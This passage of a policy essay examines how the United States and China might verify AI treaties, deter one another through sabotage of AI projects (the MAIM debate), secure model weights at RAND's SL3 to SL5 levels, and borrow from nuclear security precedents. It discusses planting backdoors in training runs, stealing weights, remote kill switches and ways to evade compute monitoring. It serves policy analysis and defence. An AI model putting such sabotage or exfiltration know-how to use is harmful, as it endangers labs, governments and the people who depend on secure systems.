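The draft also blurs the line between inspection and spying. Each country promises not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of checking compliance, a Cold War treaty term that covers satellites and the interception of signals. Scher and colleagues include cyber capabilities, as long as their use follows international law. If Chinese intelligence broke into an American developer's network to look for a forbidden training run, the company's security staff could not be sure whether they were allowed to remove the intruders. Unlike a satellite, a hacker who reaches a model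 may be able to copy it. Scher and Thiergart mention stealing a rival's model to test it, as a substitute for technical checks that are not ready. A treaty that relies on secure weights would have to exclude such theft.

Remote switches are another risk, because an intruder who got control of one could shut down a country's AI services. The draft allows devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely, and the commentary suggests switches that the United States and China could use to permanently shut down each other's clusters.

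Supporters reply that nuclear powers have allowed inspections near their secrets before. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned most American and Soviet missiles with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons. For thirteen years, inspectors could visit sites that had once made these missiles, and could constantly watch the perimeter and gates of some. They could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and x-ray some of them, but they could not enter the vehicles or the plants, so they learned very little beyond whether a missile was leaving. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the two sides carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years and shared almost all the measurements their missiles sent back during test flights.

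This is good evidence that hostile governments will accept foreign inspectors when the checks are narrow, but weaker evidence that the same method would work for AI. Moving a missile takes a large truck, whereas a ten-terabyte model fits on a hard drive in a coat pocket. Inspectors outside a data center could measure its electricity use, heat and network traffic, which indicate how hard the chips are working but not reliably what they are doing. Scher and colleagues accept that cameras, devices on the chips and inspectors inside the building would probably also be necessary.

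Arms control has also had disappointments. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse, but Scher notes that none has ever done so. The MIRI draft copies this right and allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country if both the United States and China approve, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

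### Checks that exist and checks that are still research

A technical check could reduce the conflict if it confirmed a country's compliance without exposing its data. In one method, a data center keeps a register of what each of its chips has done. The other side picks samples from the register, and a separate data center that both sides trust reruns them. If the results match, the register is probably accurate, and the parties can work out whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden training run. The inspectors can learn whether the samples matched without seeing the code or data.

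The estimates in the table come from Scher and Thiergart in 2024 and Barnett and colleagues in 2025.

| Check | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips have stayed in place | Possible now, given access |
| Protected informants and interviews with staff | Hidden sites, secret copies, false declarations | Possible within a year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips can run models but cannot efficiently train a large one together | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
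| Weights confined to a few registered sites | Where every copy of a model runs | One to five years of work |
| A sealed area on the chip that computes a fingerprint of the weights | The model in use is the one that testers examined | One to four years, and current chips may not resist a state |
| A tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip | The chip does only the declared work | One to three years to add to existing chips, and no working prototype in 2025 |
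| A data center that both sides trust | Declared work matches what the chips really did | Possibly years of joint work |

The estimates are old, but their order probably still holds. In 2026 Scher again described whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work as straightforward, and checks on how chips are used as needing significant research. Harack and colleagues, a larger team that includes Scher, think that rules on computation in data centers cannot be verified today but probably could be after a few years of serious effort. Their forecast assumes difficult conditions, with AI methods improving rapidly and training spread over many small data centers. MIRI researchers wrote most of this technical work, and because MIRI favors a halt, they have some reason to be optimistic about verification. That makes their low ratings for several key tools fairly persuasive.

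The trusted data center is the hardest to arrange. Many companies contribute to an AI chip, and either government might suspect that the other got one of these companies to plant a backdoor. Open designs for secure processors exist, but those processors are far slower than the best AI chips.

Most of these checks would show whether a country is keeping to the cap, but not whether its weights are safe from theft. To check the weights' security, the parties could verify the limit on outgoing data that the SL5 draft requires. Both sides could inspect the design of the device that enforces the limit, since knowing the design would not let anyone send data faster. A sealed meter on the line would then show how much data had left the building without revealing its contents. The meter would not catch someone who carried out a disk, so the site would still need searches at the door, which both governments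 already know how to do.

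## Superintelligence Strategy: secure against terrorists, exposed to rivals

Governments that cannot agree on a treaty might still restrain one another with threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out such an approach in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They fear that a state could dominate its rivals if it alone built superintelligence, and that much weaker models could help terrorists spread diseases or disable computer networks.

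Superintelligence Strategy has three parts. Competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces, has little to do with lab security. Nonproliferation requires labs that terrorists cannot steal from, while deterrence requires that rival governments be able to watch and sabotage those same labs.

### Keeping powerful models from terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues divide nonproliferation into the security of chips, information and AI systems. Governments would track the most advanced chips and stop smugglers from supplying terrorists. Developers would protect their weights and research secrets, and build safeguards that stop ordinary customers from using a model as a weapon. Each kind of security makes up for gaps in the others. For example, a thief who steals the weights still needs chips to run the model.

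Research secrets are less useful to terrorists than model weights are. A group that learned how to train a capable model cheaply would still need data, engineers and many chips, whereas a group that had the weights would need only enough chips to run the model. A rival state already has the data, engineers and chips, so it gains much more from the secrets.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rival states share an interest in this part of the strategy, because terrorists with a stolen model threaten them all. The political scientist James Fearon suggests something similar in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays. The United States and the Soviet Union realized they both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and he thinks the United States and China might likewise both want to contain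 AI that helps people make chemical and biological weapons. He warns that this would be harder than containing nuclear weapons, because scientists would benefit greatly from wide access to the same AI and forbidden work is difficult to detect. Those problems mostly concern limits on how people use AI, so an agreement that developers must guard their weights would be narrower and easier to reach.

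### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls its deterrence regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating reply. Under MAIM, states would have little reason to seek sole control of superintelligence because they would expect rivals to sabotage any such project before it succeeded.

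The clearest example of such a bid for dominance is what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. The paper argues that this could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

A worried rival would start with espionage and quiet sabotage, such as getting an insider to tamper with training data. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that countries build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

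*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM mainly as a description of how states would behave anyway and denies that it is a call to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, find it unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It is partly both, because *Superintelligence Strategy* also asks governments to preserve the conditions that make sabotage possible.

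### How secure a lab should be

Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to be able to keep out well-financed terrorists and stop insiders from leaking or stealing. They do not ask for protection against the top state programs, and one of their headings reads "Superpower-Proof Information Security Is Implausible". They do not state the goal in RAND's terms, but it clearly falls short of SL5 and comes close to SL3, which covers well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees.

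Whether or not AI projects can be secured against rival states, MAIM gives states a reason to hold back. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, recommends that states avoid hardening AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. It counts the "remarkably lax" security of most labs among the reasons deterrence can work at all. RAND treats the same weakness as a problem to solve.

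Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, state the condition more exactly. The main projects need security strong enough to keep models from non-state actors, but weak enough for countries to see and sabotage each other's progress. They list whether labs' security will fall within that range as an open research question. They rate the risk of misuse under mutual sabotage as low and the risk of war as high. Both work for MIRI, which favors a worldwide halt.

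### A lab moves from SL3 to SL5

Suppose an American lab that has reached SL3 decides to move to SL5 and follows the SL5 Task Force's draft standard.

SL3 should already stop criminal groups most of the time, so the new measures add only a small margin of safety against them. That margin would matter more if AI tools gave criminals some of the skills that only states have today. Most of the additional spending is meant to stop attackers far more capable than criminal groups.

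At SL3, a rival intelligence service could hope to steal the weights, read researchers' messages, recruit an engineer or corrupt a training run. At SL5, the isolated network, two-person approval and strict vetting would close most of these routes. The service would have to rely much more on what it can see from outside, such as construction, electricity use, chip purchases and the products the lab releases, none of which reveals whether the lab has automated its research.

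The move would also stop the service from using milder forms of sabotage, such as quietly corrupting a training run, because the service could no longer reach the run. But the service could still fire a missile at the building or attack the power station that supplies it. RAND's levels concern theft, so a lab could reach SL5 without being able to survive a bombing.

The rival's leaders would now have to guess how far the lab had got. Suppose their analysts expect it to automate its research in 18 months, and that sabotage takes three months to prepare and carry out. If the estimate could be wrong by one month, leaders who want to be sure of acting in time can wait 14 months before starting. If it could be wrong by nine months, they can wait only six. Secrecy has brought the decision forward by eight months, even though the lab has not sped up. The leaders are also more likely to attack a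 project that was never close to automating its research.

The months before the move may be the most dangerous. If the Task Force meets its target for the switch, a rival that learned of the decision would have at most six months before it lost its best chance to steal the model or plant a backdoor. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

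Strong security could also discourage a rival from attacking by making an attack pointless. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND includes hardening and concealment among the ways to avert attacks on AI projects. But he points out that a defense with some weak points may help little, since the attacker can target those. He adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's progress, whether or not it is true. He also notes that China might see no advantage in sabotage, because it could let American companies do the expensive early work, steal the results and try to apply them better. In that case, a move to SL5 would take away China's preferred option and might make sabotage more attractive.

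### Stopping criminals while letting spies in

A lab can, in principle, keep out terrorists and criminals but not foreign spies, and a lab at SL3 largely does. Staying in that position is harder, because the SL3 measures have to expand as criminals improve, and each new measure may also keep out some foreign spies.

A lab also cannot choose which states get in. Weaknesses that let China watch an American project are also open to other capable intelligence services, including those of states that might pass a model to armed groups. Even a rival that also wants to keep models from terrorists could lose a stolen copy, as the National Security Agency lost the hacking tool later used in the WannaCry attack.

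Sabotage can help criminals, because anyone who finds a backdoor that a saboteur planted in a lab's systems can use it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but both choose sabotage. The following made-up numbers show why, with the American result first in each pair and the Chinese result second.

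| | China leaves the US alone | China sabotages the US |
|---|---|---|
| US leaves China alone | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US sabotages China | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China each gain 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Now suppose each act of sabotage also makes it easier for terrorists to obtain a powerful model, which lowers both countries' payoffs by 2. Sabotage then leaves the country that commits it 1 worse off, whatever the other does, so neither commits it. Root likewise finds that adding shared dangers such as misuse and proliferation to his model could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation, though his other additions, including "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes, made the rivalry worse. How well this reasoning about shared dangers applies to real governments depends on whether they think those dangers are large.

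### Whether the threat of sabotage is stable

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. They think four are clearly missing: there is no obvious line that would call for a response if crossed, rivals may not be able to see each other's progress, they may not know who attacked them, and governments do not yet share an understanding of the rules. They consider the other three uncertain, including whether sabotage would succeed. They also doubt that China would carry out the threat, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

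MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably hit only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games its author has seen, sabotage slowed the American and Chinese projects but never stopped them, though he concedes that the sample is small. A delay may not deter a government that believes it is competing for world dominance.

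Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not work like nuclear deterrence. Sabotage comes before a rival has won, so it does not depend on retaliation, and the fear of it can deter even if nobody can prove who was responsible. They also say deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without specifying how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test the limit. They answer the objection that sabotage only delays a rival by arguing that a government determined to race would still have to spend heavily on defenses, and that threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it toward safer ones. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a system that allows verification.

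The answers about retaliation and attribution are convincing. The answer about delay is weaker, because a sabotaged lab will try to prevent a repeat. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage is possible, since each side may strengthen its defenses until no usable method remains. A threat that works only once or twice gives the victim a strong reason to move to SL5.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its project and refuses both transparency and negotiations, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But a government might do the same because it fears thieves. From outside, an isolated network and shielded server racks look the same whether they are meant to keep a dangerous model from leaking or to hide a bid for dominance. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which measures that one state takes to protect itself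 make another feel less safe.

Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, recommends nearly the opposite. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he recalls that he and two colleagues had warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other country without nuclear weapons. He wants the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to hide, disperse and harden its own. He thinks the Cold War stayed cold because each side could strike back after an attack, not because of constant threats to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, and would neither try to win the race nor slow it down.

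Mazarr's plan also calls for the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI programs. If China followed his advice and hid its own, the United States would learn less. Mutual concealment is safe only if a government can survive misjudging its rival, and Mazarr's main disagreement with Hendrycks and Khoja is over whether it can. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so misjudging a rival's progress by six months would be survivable. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could produce it within months or years, and that the winner might then be unbeatable. If Mazarr is right, SL5 does little harm to stability. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, secrecy is dangerous, but a deterrent that only delays a rival also offers poor protection.

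Fearon's view also weakens the case for MAIM. He argues that even a country with far better AI could not safely invade a state with well-protected nuclear weapons, so governments have less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival from developing such AI first. He considers wider access to weapons of mass destruction the greater physical danger. On his account, the strategy's nonproliferation goal is more important than deterrence, and a government that had to choose between them should protect its labs.

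### Openness in place of espionage

Rivals would not need weak security to reassure them if they agreed to let each other see enough of their work. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, some carried out by AI systems so that human inspectors learn few secrets. They believe the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand this access. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs to see inside a project before it can credibly threaten to punish what is happening there. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments will not accept verification without a strong reason, and that deterrence supplies one. Their argument may hold for data centers, which a rival can find and threaten without knowing what is inside, but it is much less convincing for research. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so entangled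 that monitoring would expose both military and economic secrets. Inspections under a treaty would carry the same risk.

Barnett and Scher would begin with agreements against secret or hardened development, and they think early ones may be critical. Governments could ban data centers on submarines or in bunkers, for example, and start tracking where all AI chips are. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1972, when they limited their missile defenses so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. The later Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly over one another's territory to observe military activity. Barnett and Scher also suggest lengthening the time a country would need to pull ahead in secret, for instance by dismantling data centers. They admit that AI able to automate research could make that time very short even with few chips.

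Such agreements need not leave the weights unprotected, because security measures differ in how much they hide from a rival.

| Measure | Effect on thieves | Effect on a rival government |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on outgoing data | Makes it very slow to copy the weights over the network | A spy could still send out a short report on progress |
| Two people must approve operations on the weights | Stops an insider acting alone | Makes quiet tampering harder |
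| Isolated network and strict vetting of staff | Blocks most routes into the lab | Hides progress and prevents most quiet sabotage |
| Data center in a bunker | Adds little | Protects the project from missiles and hides its size |
| Shared register of chips and sites | None | Shows where a large project could be running |

Governments could allow the cap on outgoing data and the approval rule, ban bunkers, and use the register to replace some of the information that an isolated network hides. This would protect the weights while leaving the largest projects visible and within reach of missiles. But quiet sabotage would become much harder, so deterrence would not survive in the form that "Superintelligence Strategy" describes.

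MIRI would solve the problem by drawing the line earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centers. Outsiders can observe chip factories and large data centers without access to the labs, so they would not need to know how far a lab's research had progressed. The essay acknowledges that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. The line would also miss a lab that used few chips to greatly improve an existing model. Barnett and Scher consider such an improvement very hard for rivals to detect in time.

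These agreements are easier to reach while governments can still decide together what must stay visible, before labs close themselves off, which may become possible from 2028. Once labs have closed, each government would have to give up protection it had already paid for, without knowing what the other was hiding.

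## Nuclear security: how rival states came to share protection standards

Over the past half-century, the United States, Russia, China and most other countries have accepted common rules for guarding plutonium and enriched uranium, the ingredients of nuclear bombs. Each country still keeps its own defenses secret. The United States has also helped a rival guard its finished weapons a few times.

Governments are responsible for nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear material and plants against theft and sabotage. It is separate from safeguards, under which inspectors check that a government is not turning its civilian material into weapons.

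Governments accept far more outside checking under safeguards than they do for nuclear security. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations system's nuclear body, carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). For nuclear security, the agency's experts completed only five physical protection missions in the year to June 2025, all by invitation, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025).

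A treaty that capped AI training would need something like nuclear safeguards. A standard for guarding model weights is closer to nuclear security, as long as the expected thief is a criminal or terrorist rather than another government.

| Instrument | What is binding | Who checks | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention of 1980 | Protection of civilian material in international transport, and laws against theft | Each state, for itself | Anything that national law protects or that would endanger security |
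| Amendment of 2005 | The same, plus protection at home and against sabotage | Each state's own regulator | The same |
| IAEA recommendations | Nothing, unless a law or supply agreement refers to them | Supplier countries, where an agreement lets them visit | Site plans and threat assessments |
| IAEA advisory missions | Nothing | Foreign experts whom the host invites | Findings, unless the host releases them |
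| Resolution 1540 of 2004 | "Appropriate effective" controls in every UN member state | A Security Council committee that reads states' own reports | Whatever a state leaves out of its report |

### The convention and its long delay

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), opened for signature in March 1980 and took effect in 1987. It sorts material into three categories by type and quantity. When stored during transport, material in the lowest category must be kept where access is controlled. Material in the highest category must be kept in a guarded area inside a barrier, open only to people whose trustworthiness has been checked, with guards in close contact with response forces.

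Members may export nuclear material, or import it from a non-member, only with assurances that the shipment will have this protection. Countries outside the convention must therefore meet the standard to trade nuclear material with members. Members must also make theft of the material a crime, prosecute or extradite suspects, and warn any other states that appear to be affected by a theft. No international inspectors check whether members meet these obligations.

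The original convention did not require states to protect nuclear plants, or to apply its protection levels to material that never left the country. The 2005 amendment added both requirements, along with twelve principles. States must have a licensing system, inspections, penalties, and a regulator that is independent of the bodies promoting nuclear energy. They must also base protection on a current assessment of the threat and build several layers of protection that a thief would have to get through.

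These duties have large exceptions. States apply the principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", and responsibility for protection within a State "rests entirely with that State". The amendment also excludes military material, which makes up most of the world's stock of weapons-usable plutonium and uranium. The preamble notes only that this material receives, and will continue to receive, stringent protection.

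Even so, the amendment took nearly eleven years to enter into force. It needed ratification by two-thirds of the convention's members, so every country that joined the convention without accepting the amendment raised the number required. The United States ratified only in 2015. Nicaragua's ratification in April 2016 brought the total to 102 of 152 members, enough to meet the threshold. States thus had no binding treaty duty to protect civilian plants and material at home until 36 years after the convention's first signatures.

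The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists 138 parties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, counts 163 member states in the original convention. Some countries have probably not joined more because they lack legal staff than because they object to the content. The IAEA helped 13 countries draft nuclear security laws in the year to June 2025, and met members of parliament from the Gambia and Zambia to learn what was keeping their countries from joining.

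### Recommendations with a supplier behind them

The technical detail is in a separate IAEA document, INFCIRC/225. The agency published its first recommendations in 1972 and has revised the document repeatedly, most recently in 2010, according to *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025). Another revision is under way. Experts could update the advice without changing the 1980 convention. Similarly, an AI agreement could name a security level and leave the list of controls to a technical body.

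The recommendations are not binding, but some suppliers make them so. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series*, a paper published by the Australian government, explains that certain bilateral agreements require INFCIRC/225 to be applied to any nuclear material supplied under them. American officials have used such terms since 1974 to compare the protection of American-supplied material with the recommendations, and by the early 2010s they had made about 130 visits to nearly 50 countries. The most intrusive foreign checks in nuclear security came from suppliers, who could refuse to sell. The United States tried to use AI chips in the same way in its Diffusion Rule, which it later abandoned.

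The IAEA sends its own security review missions only when a country invites them. The IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) describes how international experts review the host's rules, plants, transport or computer security, as the host chooses. More than 60 countries have hosted a mission since 1996, including the United States and China. The host also decides whether the experts return to check whether it followed their advice. With the host's permission, the agency adds good practices to a database of more than 500 entries, which only official contacts in each country can read.

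Confidentiality probably explains why so many governments agree to the missions, but it also means that neighboring countries learn little about whether a plant is secure. In the Harvard Gazette's *Our nuclear insecurity* (2014), Harvard specialist Matthew Bunn feared that governments would end up offering "assurances that don't provide any assurance". Luongo (2012) argued that nuclear security lagged behind safeguards, safety and arms control because those systems all require some transparency or verification. The amendment has since made more duties binding, but its members still check their own compliance.

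### The Security Council's shortcut

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) obliges all states to secure and physically protect nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials, and to keep them from non-state actors. The council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the council bind every member, so no country had to ratify it. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) observes that this was quicker than the usual process of making a treaty. The vote was unanimous, so China, Russia and the United States all supported the resolution. Pakistan, then a council member, also voted for it, only months after the world learned that its scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had run a nuclear smuggling network.

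Rival states agreed on Resolution 1540 quickly, partly because it is vague. It requires "appropriate" and "effective" measures without listing what those are, and governments report on themselves. By March 2026, 185 countries had sent a first report, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing from an organization that follows the council. The committee that reads the reports had six of the nine experts it should have. States have argued for years about these experts, who help countries carry out the resolution. Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly, while the United States wants to give them more freedom. In the UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, British diplomats complain that "unwarranted objections" keep the experts from attending outreach events.

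### Locks for a rival's weapons

None of these rules cover the weapons themselves. The United States has several times had to decide whether to help another nuclear power guard its weapons, and the first decision was about locks.

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon so that the people holding it cannot arm it without a code from higher command. President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, after members of Congress had found some of these weapons on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. The United States also had reason to want Soviet weapons locked, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war. That December a senior Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly to inform the Soviet government. The United States kept the designs secret. The Soviet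 Union later used coded locks of its own, though it is uncertain how much the American example influenced them.

Help went much further after the Cold War. Bunn (2012), in *Beyond Crises*, describes soldiers firing cannon into a runway to scare off a crowd so that they could fly nuclear weapons out during the unrest of the Soviet collapse. In 1991 Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction program. The program paid for safer railcars, containers, fences and the destruction of missiles. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their Soviet warheads to Russia. American and Russian weapons laboratories also worked together to improve inventories of plutonium and uranium.

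The Russians accepted this help because they were short of money, but for years they kept Americans out of warhead storage sites. As a result, American officials could not always see whether equipment they had paid for was in use. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining joint security work at the end of 2014, after the conflict over Ukraine began.

China received much less. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until 1997, took part in the cooperation with China. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) describes China as a latecomer that was eager to learn about nuclear science, power, safety and security after relations opened in the 1970s. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began joint work on guarding nuclear material in the mid-1990s, but it stopped after a congressional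 committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. The United States did not supply China with PALs.

Legal limits and mistrust restricted the help the United States gave Pakistan. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had secretly spent almost $100 million on helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, including on helicopters, night-vision goggles and radiation detectors. The administration did not share permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping countries outside the five recognized nuclear powers to make or control nuclear weapons, and government lawyers thought sharing the locks might violate it. Pakistani officers also feared that American locks would contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons, and they would not show the Americans where some of the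 equipment went.

### What made sharing work

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares these four episodes in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He explains the results largely by how much know-how a technology requires. For a simple device, sharing the general idea can be enough, which is roughly what happened with the first PALs. A complicated system works only if experts pass on skills they cannot fully write down, which takes long contact and risks exposing secrets about the weapons. Such transfers therefore need scientists who already trust one another. American and Soviet weapons scientists had measured each other's test explosions on site in 1988, so some of them had already worked together when the Soviet Union collapsed.

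The China case fits this explanation, since the laboratories had worked together for only a few years before the spying charges. But the charges might have ended the work even if the scientists had been closer. Four cases with the same donor aren't enough to separate these two causes. They do suggest that neither expert ties nor a shared interest is sufficient on its own. The work with China stopped in 1999 even though Washington and Beijing both wanted Chinese material kept from terrorists.

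RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the PAL case to AI. It argues that the United States may again have an interest in making a competitor safer, and that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later. It also warns that American help might advance Chinese AI, and suggests that risk management protocols and incident reporting are safer subjects than technology.

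### Where a model differs from plutonium

Stealing nuclear material leaves a shortage that an inventory can reveal. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a plant near Moscow, took about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in portions so small that the plant wrote them off as normal losses. The police caught him by accident. Better measurement could have exposed the theft, which is why American help to Russia covered inventories as well as fences. An inventory can't detect the copying of an AI model's weights, because the original file stays in place.

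The convention's rules on recovering stolen material are useless for AI because a thief who returns the file can keep a copy. The convention also requires countries to warn each other, which would be more useful for AI than for uranium. If the weights of a model that excels at hacking leaked, governments that were warned could tell their banks and hospitals to fix known flaws before the attacks began. No AI text in force requires one government to warn another.

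The nuclear system of sorting material into categories applies only partly to AI. Two kilograms of plutonium put a shipment into the top category, and that threshold has not needed adjusting because plutonium's properties do not change. The nearest equivalent for AI models is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which becomes a less reliable guide to a model's capabilities each year as training methods improve. An AI agreement could still require stronger protection for more dangerous models, but it would have to base its categories on tests of what models can do and revise the boundaries often.

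Nuclear plants are few, large and known to their governments, and data centers big enough to train a frontier model can also be counted. But a stolen model can run in an ordinary data center, so a list of registered sites shows only where the weights are supposed to be.

Private ownership of AI companies need not rule out similar standards, since private companies also run many nuclear plants. The 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material makes the license holder primarily responsible for protection and the state responsible for the rules. A government could treat OpenAI or Zhipu the same way, but it would first need a licensing law, which the United States does not have for AI developers. It would also need a regulator that is not responsible for promoting the industry. The US Commerce Department both promotes American AI exports and controls them.

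The nuclear timetable would be too slow for AI, because a stolen AI model is probably outdated within a year, while plutonium from 1980 was still dangerous when the amendment took effect in 2016. Resolution 1540 is a better precedent, since the Security Council could impose a duty on every country in one vote. That would take nine of its fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent ones, which would probably agree only if the duty concerned criminals and terrorists and not one another. The duty would have to refer to a defined level such as SL3 to have practical effect.

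The existing resolution might already cover some models. Its "related materials" include technology on national control lists that could be used to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Diffusion Rule would have put the weights of leading closed models under American export control, and a government could argue that a model that can guide someone in making a pathogen counts as related material. Other council members could easily reject that argument, because the council had centrifuge parts and germ cultures in mind in 2004, and the committee has no power to settle the dispute.

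### Whether the same help strengthens a rival

Locks on nuclear weapons can make a rival stronger, because a government that trusts them may feel safe spreading its weapons among more units, closer to a border. But a permissive action link (PAL) on a Soviet warhead was meant to stop Soviet officers and thieves from using it without authorization, and Washington feared them too. The PAL did not stop American spies from watching the warhead or American missiles from destroying it.

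Security at SL3 works in much the same way, since it targets gangs and disloyal employees. SL4 and SL5 would also keep out the helping state's own spies, so the PAL precedent supports sharing up to SL3 but gives little reason to go further.

Helping a rival with security can also weaken the helper's own security. An engineer who explains how an American lab detects intruders is telling Chinese intelligence what to avoid. A Chinese developer, in turn, would suspect an American security chip of containing a backdoor, as Pakistani officers suspected American locks.

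Much of the useful transfer has already happened publicly, as with McNaughton's speech. RAND's SL3 controls and the SL5 Task Force's draft are public, and Chinese companies employ security engineers who can build their own versions. PAL designers, by contrast, worked in a few secret laboratories. Most of what remains is difficult, such as designing chips that protect their memory from someone with physical access. Teaching those skills takes close contact, and the best chips fall under American export controls.

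Cooperative Threat Reduction is a poor guide to dealing with China today. Russia in the 1990s needed American money and gave some access in return, whereas China can pay for its own security. The record of ties between experts is more relevant but not especially encouraging. The United States and China jointly opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. NTI met Chinese arms control and nuclear security bodies in Beijing in July 2026 to keep specialists talking.

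## The United States and China: talks on keeping powerful models from third parties

American and Chinese officials have largely stopped discussing nuclear security, but in 2026 they began to discuss AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping talked about it when they met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The Americans first described the aim as keeping the most powerful models from terrorists and criminals, the part of AI security where the two countries' interests overlap most. By early December the talks had produced a regular dialogue, a plan for an emergency line and some spoken understandings, but no published commitment on how AI companies guard their models.

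### What officials announced in Beijing

The two governments had already held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president in Washington.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview revived the idea. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), a commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls the model's announcement on 7 April the turning point. Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in software, and Anthropic let selected organizations, none of them Chinese, use it to repair their systems. Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

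On 14 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He said the aim was to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

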